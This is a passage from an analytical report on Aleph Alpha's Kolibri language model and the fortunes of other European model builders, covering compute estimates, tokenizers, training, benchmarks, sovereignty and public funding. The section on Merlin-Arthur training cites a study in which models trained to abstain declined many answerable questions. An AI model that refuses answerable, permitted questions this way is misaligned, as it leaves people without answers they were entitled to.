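Le Fil IA reports that Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri on 20 trillion tokens with 768 Nvidia B200 chips and then on another 3.44 trillion. Kumar rounds the total to about 24 trillion. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × (3.46 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

This allows a comparison with the company's earlier models:

| | Luminous-supreme (2022) | Pharia-1 (2024) | Kolibri (2026) |
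|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 7 billion | 78.1 billion |
| Active per token | 70 billion | 7 billion | 3.46 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.6 trillion | 7.7 trillion | About 24 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 |
| Who may use the parameters | Not published | Researchers and teachers, or customers with a contract | Anyone |

Aleph Alpha's training compute only doubled in four years, so most of the progress since Luminous must have come from design, data and later stages of training. Training Kolibri took about a fortieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4 and a twentieth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

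At the illustrative prices from the introduction, the run would have cost about $2.8 million. It would have taken the 768 chips 75 days at 10^14 useful operations per second each, and probably less because a B200 is much faster. Training an ordinary model with 78.1 billion parameters, all of them active, on the same text would have taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the AI Act's threshold. It would have cost more than $60 million, most of what Aleph Alpha had in the bank at the end of 2025.

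Andrulis had objected to the expensive contest over the largest models, and Kolibri was not part of it, so its release does little to contradict his position. The Dieter Schwarz Foundation's research grant averages €30 million a year, about 12 times the cost of the final training run, but it also has to cover salaries, experiments and failed runs. It is unclear from the published descriptions of Kolibri whether the grant paid for it.

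### More German text, and a tokenizer after all

More than a fifth of Kolibri's training text, at least 4.8 trillion tokens, was German. Pharia-1 was trained on 378 billion tokens of German web text. Kolibri's total also exceeds the 4 trillion that Hartel and Dürr had thought necessary. Public datasets offer less than half of that total, so most of the German text must have come from Aleph Alpha's own web crawl, repeated text or text that other models had rewritten.

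The company that had spent years trying to get rid of tokenizers gave Kolibri an ordinary one, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. On average, a token covers 4.90 bytes of German text, compared with 4.35 for the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. The saving in tokens is:

1 − 4.35 / 4.90 ≈ 11.2%

Kolibri's tokenizer splits a German file of one million bytes, perhaps 500 pages, into about 204,000 tokens, compared with 230,000 for GPT-5's. In English, it needs 2% more tokens than GPT-5's (4.58 bytes per token against 4.67), a small disadvantage for a company with mostly German customers. The saving in German should be greater over Llama 3.1, which averaged only 3.4 bytes per token in an earlier Aleph Alpha test. If the texts were comparable, Kolibri would need about 30% fewer tokens.

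In the same test, the tokenizer-free HAT version of Llama covered 6.1 bytes per step, so a HAT model might process German text in about 20% fewer steps than Kolibri. However, Aleph Alpha also reported that HAT compressed German 40% better than Llama 3.1 8B on average across its evaluations, and a good German tokenizer seems to achieve about the same improvement.

Aleph Alpha probably went back to a tokenizer mainly to make the model easier to run. HAT had needed a modified copy of vLLM, the software many companies already use to run models, and businesses will rarely install special software to try a free model. Kolibri works with vLLM itself, with small additions for reading its reasoning and its requests to other programs.

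HAT also has less to offer in a mixture of experts, because its small encoder and decoder cost the same however little computation the backbone needs. In the English example from the HAT paper, these small parts add about 8% to the cost of a backbone with 9.2 billion parameters. If only 3.46 billion were active, the same parts would add 22%:

2 × (4,100 + 690) × 55 million / (690 × 3.46 billion) ≈ 0.22

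A third reason may be that splitting text into words works poorly for program code and mathematics, and a reasoning model that calls other programs has to write a lot of both. HAT did not necessarily fail, but its main advantage was over tokenizers that other developers had fitted to English, and Aleph Alpha could also gain that advantage by fitting its own tokenizer to German.

### Merlin-Arthur training

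Kolibri's makers also used Merlin-Arthur training, which is meant to make the model itself decline to answer when the text it has received does not support an answer. In 2023 Aleph Alpha had promised that an assistant based on Luminous could withhold any answer without a matching source, but that check took place outside the model.

The name comes from a thought experiment in theoretical computer science. King Arthur has to decide whether a statement is true but can't work it out alone. The wizard Merlin can, and shows him evidence. Arthur doesn't trust Merlin, so he needs a check that accepts good evidence and rejects bad evidence. The machine-learning version usually adds a second wizard, Morgana, who tries to mislead him.

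For a language model, the evidence is a piece of text. Take the clerk in a housing office who asks whether an applicant with a given income qualifies for a subsidy. Merlin supplies the paragraph with the income limit, and the model, in the role of Arthur, should answer. Morgana supplies a paragraph that looks just as relevant but lacks the limit, perhaps because it deals with a different subsidy. The model should now decline, and training penalises it if it gives a wrong answer instead. Two probabilities measure its success:

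completeness = P(correct answer | Merlin's text), which should be close to 1

soundness error = P(wrong answer | Morgana's text), which should be close to 0

Both measures are necessary, because a model that always declines has a perfect soundness error of 0 but is useless, while one that always answers may do well on completeness but invents a limit whenever the paragraph lacks one. Morgana is meant to prevent shortcuts. If the training data contained unanswerable questions written by people instead, the model might learn to decline whenever a text is short or off the subject. Morgana searches for misleading texts, so it can find and exploit such habits until training removes them.

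However, training with Morgana only teaches the model to resist the kinds of deception Morgana finds. A real archive contains others, such as an outdated regulation that clearly states its limit. The model would correctly classify an answer based on that regulation as supported by the text, but the applicant would still get the wrong decision.

Models trained to decline can easily end up declining too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models answer questions with the help of retrieved documents when they should, and abstain when they should not answer. It does not cover Merlin-Arthur training, but it compares three models trained to abstain by other methods with the models they were based on. One of them, Abstain-R1, scored 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for its base model, largely because it abstained on questions that other models answered correctly.

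The two Trust-Align models in the test are closer to what Aleph Alpha wants, because they were trained to answer only from the documents. The larger one abstained on 401 questions that had an answer. Before that training, the model got 52.4% of these right, so abstaining gave up about 210 correct answers to avoid at most 191 wrong ones. The questions were not unusually hard, since the other models in the test averaged 64.5% on them.

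Whether this is a bad bargain depends on the harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs k points. Answering a question with a probability p of being right pays only if:

p > k / (1 + k)

At 52.4%, answering is worthwhile only if k is below about 1.1. A wrong decision on a housing subsidy can lead to an appeal and months without money, while if the model declines, the clerk spends a few minutes reading. For her, k is surely much higher than 1, and the cautious model suits her better. DeclineCraft also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which puts models that keep strictly to the documents, as officials would want, at a disadvantage. For someone who uses Kolibri to draft speeches or write code, frequent refusals would be a nuisance.

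### How good Kolibri is

Kumar reports that in Aleph Alpha's own evaluation, Kolibri outperformed every compared model of its size in both German and English. But Kolibri is a mixture of experts, so its "size" can refer to either the computation it uses or the memory it needs. It should easily outperform models that use similar computation, which have 3 or 4 billion parameters. A win against models that need similar memory, which have around 80 billion, would be more impressive.

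The company's technical report is titled *A sovereign European model on the Pareto frontier*. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the comparison is both better and cheaper. If three models score 60, 65 and 70 points and cost $1, $4 and $3 to run, the first and third are on the frontier. The second is not, because the third scores higher and costs less. The first has the lowest score but is on the frontier because it is the cheapest. The title therefore claims that Kolibri is good value, which is more modest and more believable than Aleph Alpha's 2023 claim that Luminous was on a par with the world's best models.

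LeMagIT was less enthusiastic than Kumar. It wrote three days after the release that Kolibri was not the most capable open-weight reasoning model, and that its strengths were German, compliance with European law and efficiency. Kolibri is certainly even further behind the best commercial models. Training it took a small fraction of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 four years earlier, and better methods can make up for only part of the difference.

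One independent test includes Kolibri. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, examined whether language models carry English ways of putting things into other languages. English speakers write "The water feels cold", for example, while Germans write "Das Wasser fühlt sich kalt an", literally "The water feels itself cold". The word-for-word copy "Das Wasser fühlt kalt" is wrong. The team, which included native speakers of each language, put together 5,583 pairs of natural and copied sentences in seven languages and checked which of the two a model found more probable. The score for a sentence S is:

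score(S) = [log p(S) − log p_words(S)] / number of tokens

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole sentence. The second is the logarithm of the probability of its words taken separately, based on how common they are. Subtracting the second term and dividing by the length keeps a sentence from scoring higher just because it is short and uses common words. A model fails on a pair if the copied sentence scores higher.

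Kolibri was one of 11 models in the test that focused on a language other than English. Overall, these models distinguished natural from copied sentences much better in their focus languages than in other non-English languages. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, which suggests that training text matters more than size for this ability. Both findings support Aleph Alpha's decision to train a model with few active parameters on so much German. But even these models generally made fewer mistakes in English than in other languages, and the results describe the whole group, so they are only indirect evidence about Kolibri's German.

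The unnatural sentences in the German part of the test are also less jarring than the example suggests. Native speakers strongly preferred the natural sentence in 240 of the 423 usable pairs and slightly preferred it in the other 183. "Ich habe meinen Arm gebrochen" (I have broken my arm) sounds a little English, but no citizen would misunderstand it in a letter.

Cohere's multilingual Aya models were also in the test, apparently among the 28 that Nakai and colleagues class as centred on English. Kolibri could give the merged company a model with a stronger basis in German than Cohere's own models have.

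A rival with nearly the same design appeared the following month. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) presents an open model from the Russian company Yandex with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. It scored 86.5% on a new test of Russian facts, ahead of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active (83.2%), and one from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active (72.8%). Yandex designed the test, so the scores should be read with some caution, but they make it plausible that a model built like Kolibri can beat much larger ones on knowledge of a single country. Yandex's release also means that Aleph Alpha's design alone gives the company no lasting lead.

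In *Kolibri and Europe's Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem*, Hoeijmakers (2026) found the model less interesting than the research capability, industrial capital, cloud infrastructure and decades of accumulated knowledge around it. The low cost of the training run supports this view. Many companies could afford $2.8 million for chips, but few have a large collection of cleaned German text, and fewer still have a shareholder with spare data-centre capacity.

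### How sovereign the training was

Aleph Alpha uses the word "sovereign" in two senses in its launch post. One is that customers can run Kolibri on any server without sending data elsewhere, and nobody outside can change the model or switch it off. This claim is sound, and it is stronger than it was for any earlier Aleph Alpha model because the Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification.

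The other sense concerns how the model was made. Teams in Germany built it and trained it in Germany and Finland, "under European and German law, with no foreign control". Soofi S, a smaller model from a group of German research institutions, has a stricter claim because it used only German computers, according to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi S 30B-A3B* (2026). Kolibri's staff and training locations were European, but all 768 chips came from Nvidia, so an American export ban could hinder the development of a successor.

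Foreign models also influenced the training text. The model card lists three of them:

| Model | Developer | Use in Kolibri's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Google, United States | Rephrased English web text |
| Mistral NeMo | Mistral, France, with Nvidia, United States | Rephrased German web text |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba, China | Labelled data for the quality filters |

Rephrasing has the more direct effect, because Kolibri was trained on sentences generated by another model. It could reproduce that model's errors and patterns, including English turns of phrase in the German text. Even the model used for the German part was only partly European, since Mistral had developed it with Nvidia.

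Aleph Alpha used Qwen to help select Kolibri's training text, but not to write any of it. In this method, a large model grades a sample of documents, a small filter is trained to imitate the grades, and the filter then sorts the remaining documents. If Qwen gave slightly lower grades to articles critical of the Chinese government, for example, the filter could remove thousands of such articles without anyone noticing. Aleph Alpha knew of this risk, having measured political bias in Chinese open models, and it filtered Kolibri's training data for such bias. This precaution is sensible, but it works only for the kinds of bias that the team thought to look for.

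These dependencies are much milder than those of an authority that runs Llama. The developers published all three models with open weights, so none of them could see Aleph Alpha's data or stop the training. "No foreign control" is therefore accurate if control means the power to interfere. But not all the work in Kolibri is European, and the model card does not claim that it is.

Kumar writes that Aleph Alpha designed Kolibri with the AI Act in mind "from the ground up". The open licence probably exempts the company from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Both will matter to lawyers at a customer such as a German car supplier, because the launch post also promises customers "intellectual-property safety".

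The licence covers the parameters and configuration files, while Aleph Alpha keeps the rights to its training code and methods. Cohere will control those rights once the merger closes. A ministry that has downloaded Kolibri can keep using and adapting it whatever Cohere decides, because an Apache licence cannot be withdrawn from people who comply with it. But the model's knowledge ends in June 2026, and Cohere, which has its main headquarters in Toronto, will decide whether there is a newer Kolibri.

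## How other European model builders fared, and why

On 6 October 2026, three days after Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, the Paris company Mistral presented Large 4. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, 14 times as many as Kolibri does. Mistral is four years younger than Aleph Alpha and did not exist in February 2023, when Jonas Andrulis said his team was playing in the Champions League. Both companies sell to European businesses and governments and must follow the same AI Act, so location alone can't explain why Aleph Alpha fell so far behind.

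### Mistral's five funding rounds

Mistral has raised €5.79 billion in five rounds. Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised it since its founding, lists them as €105 million in June 2023, €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024, €1.7 billion in September 2025 and €3 billion in September 2026. Press reports described about €132 million of the 2024 round as debt. Excluding that debt, Mistral has raised around 40 times what shareholders have paid into Aleph Alpha. The ratio was about seven when Aleph Alpha turned from large models to software in August 2024.

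ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for producing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral's 2025 round. This made it the largest shareholder, with 11%, according to École Polytechnique (2025), where two of Mistral's three founders studied. ASML also received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, but only in an advisory role. The founders together kept majority control, AFP reported. By contrast, Schwarz Group's investment in Aleph Alpha came with vetoes on certain issues.

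Samsung led the 2026 round, together with the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up. TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) notes that the valuation had nearly doubled within a year, from €11.7 billion to €21 billion. Both figures are post-money, so the €21 billion includes the €3 billion of new cash. Without it, Mistral was worth about €18 billion, a rise of 54%. The existing shareholders who benefited include Nvidia and several American venture capital firms, as Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* shows.

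Mistral's revenue has grown even faster than its valuation. Asplund, in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, estimated its annual recurring revenue at $400 million in January 2026, about 20 times the figure a year earlier. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, expected $1 billion by the end of 2026. Mistral has more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus, HSBC and its own shareholder ASML.

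Some of Mistral's income may come from renting out computing power, so the billion-dollar target may not measure demand for its models alone. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's infrastructure in Europe, and Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre outside Paris.

#### How strong Large 4 is

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, using 4,000 Nvidia chips over roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. At the end of October, Mistral published the weights of an improved version. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases each, but preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%.

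Mistral also says Large 4 leads open-weight models on defensive security benchmarks, but its own chart of one such test shows Large 4 at 51% and two Chinese models at 56% and 57%. Large 4 is competitive with the best open models, which is far more than any Aleph Alpha model has achieved, but well behind the best commercial ones.

*Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the French developer site Developpez, says Mistral went from direct competitor of OpenAI to specialist in digital sovereignty because it lacked computing power and funding. In September 2026 investors valued Anthropic at nearly 40 times as much as Mistral. Mistral's advertising moved towards sovereignty, as Aleph Alpha's had, but the company went on training large models.

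### Silo AI's sale to an American chipmaker

Silo AI of Helsinki was much closer to Aleph Alpha in size. It had around 300 employees, built AI systems for corporate customers and trained open models for Finnish and other Nordic languages. Its Poro model has 34 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens:

6 × (3.4 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Silo AI trained Poro on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland that runs on AMD chips, with about four fifths of the compute Aleph Alpha used for Luminous-supreme. In July 2024 AMD agreed to buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash.

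AMD paid somewhat more for Silo AI than Aleph Alpha's valuation of around half a billion euros. Silo AI's owners received cash, while Aleph Alpha's stand to receive shares in a private company. AMD probably wanted a team that knew how to train large models on its chips when nearly everyone else used Nvidia's. The EU and Finland, which had helped pay for LUMI, got open models in return, but the engineers went to an American company.

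### Soofi S, the other German route

Germany also paid for a model without building up a company. The federal economy ministry funds a consortium of research institutes, universities and two smaller AI companies, Ellamind and Merantix Momentum. The German AI Association, of which Aleph Alpha is a member, coordinates the consortium. In July 2026 the consortium presented Soofi S, a German and English model with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active per token.

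Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, describe the training run in unusual detail. It lasted from 24 March to 13 May 2026, on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips in Deutsche Telekom's new data centre in Munich. The model learned from 26.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^9) × (2.67 × 10^13) ≈ 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This is almost exactly the compute Aleph Alpha used for Kolibri. The run took about 253,000 chip-hours, so each chip performed about 5.6 × 10^14 useful operations a second, more than five times the illustrative rate from the introduction. At $4 an hour, a plausible price for such a chip, the run would have cost about $1 million. By the same calculation, Kolibri's run would have cost about $1 million, rather than $2.8 million.

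#### An American design with more German text

For Soofi S, the consortium used the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged. Most of the layers that combine information from different tokens use Mamba instead of attention. Mamba keeps a summary of fixed size, so only 6 of the 52 layers need a KV cache, which grows by about 6 kilobytes per token. A text of 40,000 tokens therefore takes 240 megabytes per user, while the ordinary models in the comparison need 11 to 53 times as much. With 32 users at once and texts of this length, one chip running Soofi S generated about 4,800 tokens a second, nine times as many as with Mistral's 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3.

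Copying a design was also practical because existing software could run the model from the first day, unlike Aleph Alpha's tokenizer-free models.

Soofi S and Nemotron differ mainly in their training data, so comparing them gives a fairly clean test of what more German text can do. German made up 7.2% of the first stage of training and 15.3% of the second. In Nvidia's recipe, all languages other than English together account for about 5%. Droste and colleagues ran the same tests on every model and averaged the scores:

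| Model | Developer | Active parameters | English average | German average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | German consortium | 3.2 billion | 77.3 | 85.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, United States | 3.2 billion | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Alibaba, China | About 3 billion | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google, United States | 27 billion | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 70 billion | 71.1 | 79.4 |
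| EuroLLM-22B | European universities and companies | 22.6 billion | 68.9 | 76.7 |

The additional German text raised the German average by 4.6 points without lowering the English average. Scores on a test of German language proficiency rose by 15.1 points. Scores fell slightly on some tests of general factual knowledge, perhaps because the German text displaced some English web pages.

However, Qwen was better than Soofi S in both languages with about the same number of active parameters, and anyone can download it. This is awkward for Soofi S, whose main purpose was to be good at German. The advantage of Soofi S is that outsiders can check what it was trained on. The consortium lists every source of training text and how often each was used, and others can obtain the sources for about 99% of the mix. The rest is a licensed archive of German newspaper and magazine articles.

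#### Mistakes that outsiders could find

Because of this openness, people examining the published data soon found an error. One small dataset, meant to contain reworded practice questions from standard tests, also contained reworded questions from the actual GPQA science test. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that the model's GPQA score had risen steadily from 32.3 to 43.4 during the second stage of training, without a jump that might have alerted the team. The consortium removed the test from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models. A company that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without outsiders finding out.

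Soofi S was also strangely weak on one long-text task. Asked to find the most frequent words in a text of more than 32,000 tokens, it got only about 3% right, against at least 60% for Nemotron, though the two were about level on the other 12 tasks in that test. The Decoder also relays the criticism that Soofi S is "overtrained". Under a well-known rule from Google DeepMind, a model should get about 20 training tokens per parameter, and Soofi S had more than 800. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads on Soofi S, replied that the rule doesn't carry over to mixtures of experts. A simpler defence is that the rule only finds the best model for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of running it afterwards. A public authority running the model daily for years would gladly accept longer training in return for a smaller model.

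Germany still depends heavily on Nvidia for the model. Nvidia supplied the chips, the model design and the training software, and its three collections of English web text made up half of the material assembled for the first stage of training. Everything except the chips is openly available, so Nvidia could not take the model away. In July a larger version, Soofi L, was already in training, and the consortium was looking for industrial partners because it had no sales force.

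### EuroLLM, Apertus and the figures side by side

EuroLLM-22B and Apertus cover far more languages. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model that universities in Lisbon, Paris and Edinburgh built with several companies for all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. It has 22.6 billion parameters, all active for every token, and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages.

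The rule of thumb gives an estimate of 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP for training EuroLLM, about the same as for Soofi S. The estimate for Apertus is 6.3 × 10^24, about 12 times as much. Both models scored lower than Soofi S in German and English. Those scores are a poor measure of two projects that also serve speakers of languages such as Maltese or Romansh, but they show how much results depend on how a team uses its chips.

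Mistral has not published how much text it used for Large 4, so its compute has to come from the hardware. Two months on 4,000 chips is about 5.8 million chip-hours. If each chip worked as fast as those in Munich:

(5.8 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (5.6 × 10^14) ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It corresponds to about 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this kind.

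| Builder | Money | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue | Owners or funders | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | About €140 million in equity | 5 × 10^23 (Kolibri) | €41.5 million in 2025 | Founder, Schwarz Group and others | Merging into Cohere |
| Mistral | €5.8 billion, mostly equity | About 1.2 × 10^25 (Large 4, estimate) | Expected to reach $1 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Founders, ASML, Samsung, American funds and others | Independent |
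| Silo AI | Sold for $665 million | 2 × 10^23 (Poro) | Projects for companies | AMD | Part of AMD since 2024 |
| Soofi S | Federal funding | 5 × 10^23 | None | German consortium | Larger model in training in July |
| EuroLLM-22B | Mainly research funding | 5 × 10^23 | None | Universities and companies | Open model available |
| Apertus | Public funding | 6 × 10^24 | None | Swiss public institutions | Open model available |

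### Five explanations for Aleph Alpha's outcome

#### Too little capital

The technology analyst Philipp Klöckner thought Aleph Alpha's half-billion funding round in 2023 showed that Germany could not finance huge AI projects. The comparison with Mistral seems to prove him right. Mistral raised a €105 million seed round within weeks of its founding, before it had a product, and this was almost as much as the equity in Aleph Alpha's round.

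But at the end of 2025, Aleph Alpha still had more than 60% of the bank balance it held at the end of 2023. A shortage of capital may well have discouraged it from attempting a very large model, since one failed run could have used up all its money. That shortage can't explain why Luminous went without notable updates while the company had money left to spend.

Raising a lot of money does not guarantee survival either. Inflection, the Californian startup behind the chatbot Pi, raised about $1.5 billion, more than ten times as much as Aleph Alpha. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid around $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses.

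#### Too little computing power

Andrulis himself blamed the expensive contest for computing power. For models at the level of GPT-4, he was right. But Mistral did not begin at that level. Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 with 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Luminous-supreme. Mistral has not said how much text it used. Even with 8 trillion tokens, which would have been a very large amount at the time, Aleph Alpha's 512 chips could have trained such a model in:

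6 × (7 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) / (512 × 10^14) ≈ 6.6 million seconds, or 76 days

Aleph Alpha therefore had enough computing power to train the kind of model that established Mistral's reputation. A year later it did train one of the same size, Pharia-1, which trailed Mistral 7B by about 10 points on general knowledge in English. The gap probably had more to do with training data and methods, and more chips would not have closed it.

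Inflection again shows that the shortage explains only part of the outcome. The company reported using about 10^25 FLOP to train its second model, Inflection-2, which was 40 times the compute used for Luminous-supreme. It still gave up its independent course four months after announcing the model.

By 2026 the chips for a single training run were no longer the main obstacle. At $4 an hour per chip, training Mistral's Large 4 would cost about $23 million, roughly a third of Aleph Alpha's bank balance at the end of 2025. Mistral also pays for around 300 researchers, according to Franzen, and for the many experiments that come before a successful run.

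#### Slow customers

Thomas Odenwald, the former Aleph Alpha vice president, partly blamed hesitant German businesses. Public authorities were hesitant too. The F13 assistant took more than a year to reach regular use in Baden-Württemberg. Each of the 16 states can choose its own assistant, and a company that needs to show growth every year can't easily wait for them all to decide.

Mistral also sells to cautious European institutions, yet its revenue rose about 20-fold in a year. Aleph Alpha did at least 90% of its business in Germany, whereas Mistral was never limited to one country. It now operates in 20, and Bergqvist said growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America. Jean-Baptiste Bouzige, founder of the French data firm Ekimetrics, told AFP in 2025 that nobody could compete "while remaining strictly French".

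Slow customers better explain the struggles of a German company that stayed in Germany than those of European companies in general. It is harder to say whether public procurement in particular was decisive, because Mistral's published figures don't separate governments from businesses. If most of Mistral's revenue comes from companies like Airbus, it has succeeded without solving the problem Aleph Alpha had with ministries.

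#### The company's own decisions

Former employees blamed Aleph Alpha's slow decisions and its focus on German customers. The company may have been hurt more by not offering businesses a free model of its own until Kolibri, three years after Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B was free for anyone to use, including businesses, so developers could try it without a contract, compare it with other models and recommend it to their employers. Even F13 ran partly on a Mistral model.

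Mistral took money from American venture funds and Nvidia, and its founders kept control. Aleph Alpha had preferred backers from German industry to Intel, partly to protect its independence, but it still came to depend on a single shareholder.

These decisions look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. Giving away a model earns nothing directly, and a company with Aleph Alpha's funds could have gone bankrupt before popularity turned into sales. But Aleph Alpha had hardly any revenue to lose in 2023.

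#### A market with room for very few

Several developers gave up their independence in 2024, which fits Andrulis's view that nobody had a working business model for building large language models. They included Inflection, Silo AI and Adept, a San Francisco startup that had raised about $415 million to build AI agents. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team, and licensed its technology. Adept said its original plan would have required it to devote a lot of attention to raising money for its models.

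Inflection and Adept had American investors and customers and faced no AI Act at home, yet both exited within months of Aleph Alpha's change of strategy. This is strong evidence that the cause was not purely European. Independent developers had to keep raising larger sums to replace their models while competitors gave comparable ones away, and most could not do so for long.

Mistral and Cohere were exceptions. They stayed independent and grew, and in October 2026 the startup Reflection AI released its own open model, Beam. A year earlier, Gulf Times wrote that Mistral needed to prove it could survive against much larger American and Chinese competitors. Mistral has since raised another €3 billion, which shows that investors believe in it but postpones the question of whether it can live on its revenue.

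#### Where the cases cannot decide

Mistral's record shows that a European company could do better than Aleph Alpha, but not which difference between them was decisive. Mistral had founders from leading laboratories, more money, more chips, free models and a wider market, all at once. One advantage also led to another. The founders' reputation probably brought in the first €105 million, the money paid for chips and staff, and the early models attracted the next investors. Removing any one of these advantages might have stopped this process.

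The American exits show that a lack of capital or compute isn't a full explanation, since Inflection had plenty of both, but they don't show what would have happened to Aleph Alpha with the same resources. The most convincing account is that the market made the loss of independence likely for any developer of Aleph Alpha's size, and that the company's own decisions made it unlikely to be an exception. The best evidence that its decisions mattered is its weak results with a small model, for which it had enough chips and money.

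### What governments are doing about it

European governments have mostly responded to the shortage of money and chips. The Scaleup Europe Fund, worth roughly €5 billion, is meant to ensure that the continent's largest technology companies don't have to raise money abroad. TNW points out that, through the fund, publicly backed European capital took a leading role in Mistral's latest round, Europe's largest technology funding round. Luxembourg also invested in Mistral. Such a fund could have helped Aleph Alpha in 2023 only if its managers had been willing to back a company with hardly any revenue.

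The Commission's larger plan is for AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 it announced that it wanted to mobilise €20 billion for them, and by that summer it had received 76 expressions of interest. A centre of this size could supply all the chip-hours for Soofi S in about two and a half hours, and those for Large 4 in about two and a half days. No real training run could be spread over the chips that perfectly, but Europe's present developers still could not fill several gigafactories with training. Most of the capacity would have to serve people who use models, so the gigafactories would need customers, which Aleph Alpha found harder to get than chips.

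Public orders are another approach. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the Commission encouraged authorities to buy European, with an emphasis on open-source AI. Such a preference works like a subsidy that the authorities pay through higher prices. If they accept offers 20% above the cheapest foreign ones, suppliers need €600 million in orders a year to receive €100 million in support. Those orders would be more than 14 times Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue. An advantage over a direct grant is that the supplier gets the money only if it delivers something.

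Someone also has to decide which companies count as European. Mistral has American shareholders, and Aleph Alpha is about to have a Canadian owner. A rule based on ownership could exclude the company that the German government has presented as its alternative to American suppliers.

The planned merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha is another response, in which middle-sized powers pool their money, customers and researchers. Samsung's investment in Mistral is similar, although Samsung made that decision, not the South Korean government. Such partnerships don't remove the dependence on Nvidia, but they make sense if the market has room for only a few independent developers, because two small ones in different countries may not both survive.

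### Whether to pay for independent models at all

The best argument in favour is insurance. Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that politics can affect access to AI and that Europe therefore needs its own provider. Mistral profits from this argument, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the risk is real. The value of the insurance depends on how much an independent developer would reduce the damage:

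yearly value = probability of a cut-off in a given year × (damage without the developer − damage with it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cut-off has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost Europe €20 billion without a developer of its own and €15 billion with one. Having a developer would then be worth €250 million a year as insurance. That easily justifies a project like Soofi S, but it would take 12 years to add up to Mistral's latest funding round.

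Much depends on the difference between the two damages, which may be small because European companies could fall back on the American and Chinese open models they had already downloaded. But those models would become outdated, and their developers might stop publishing new ones during the same political crisis. The longer a cut-off lasted, the more it would matter whether anyone in Europe could train a successor. That takes a team with recent experience, which a government can't quickly rebuild after it has broken up.

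Outsiders can also inspect the training data of independent models, which is rarely possible with foreign ones. This is how they found the error in Soofi S. An authority that uses AI in decisions about citizens has good reason to want this access, even if another model scores a few points higher.

One argument against funding a national model is that Qwen is free and better at German than the model Germany paid for, so an office that wants summaries of German letters would gain little from a national one. A European model would also still run on American chips. The money could instead go into connecting existing models to an authority's files, which Aleph Alpha chose to do in 2024 and which its customers seemed to need most. Governments are also poor at choosing companies. German ministers celebrated Aleph Alpha in 2023, when Mistral, which went on to be more successful, was seven months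 old.

These objections are much stronger against a frontier model than against a small one. A model like Soofi S costs about $1 million in computing time plus the salaries of a few dozen people, and it keeps researchers in practice even if few offices ever use it. Competing with Anthropic or OpenAI takes billions every few years, and customers may still not prefer the result. Private investors are currently willing to take most of that risk with Mistral, which weakens the case for governments to pay for a second attempt.
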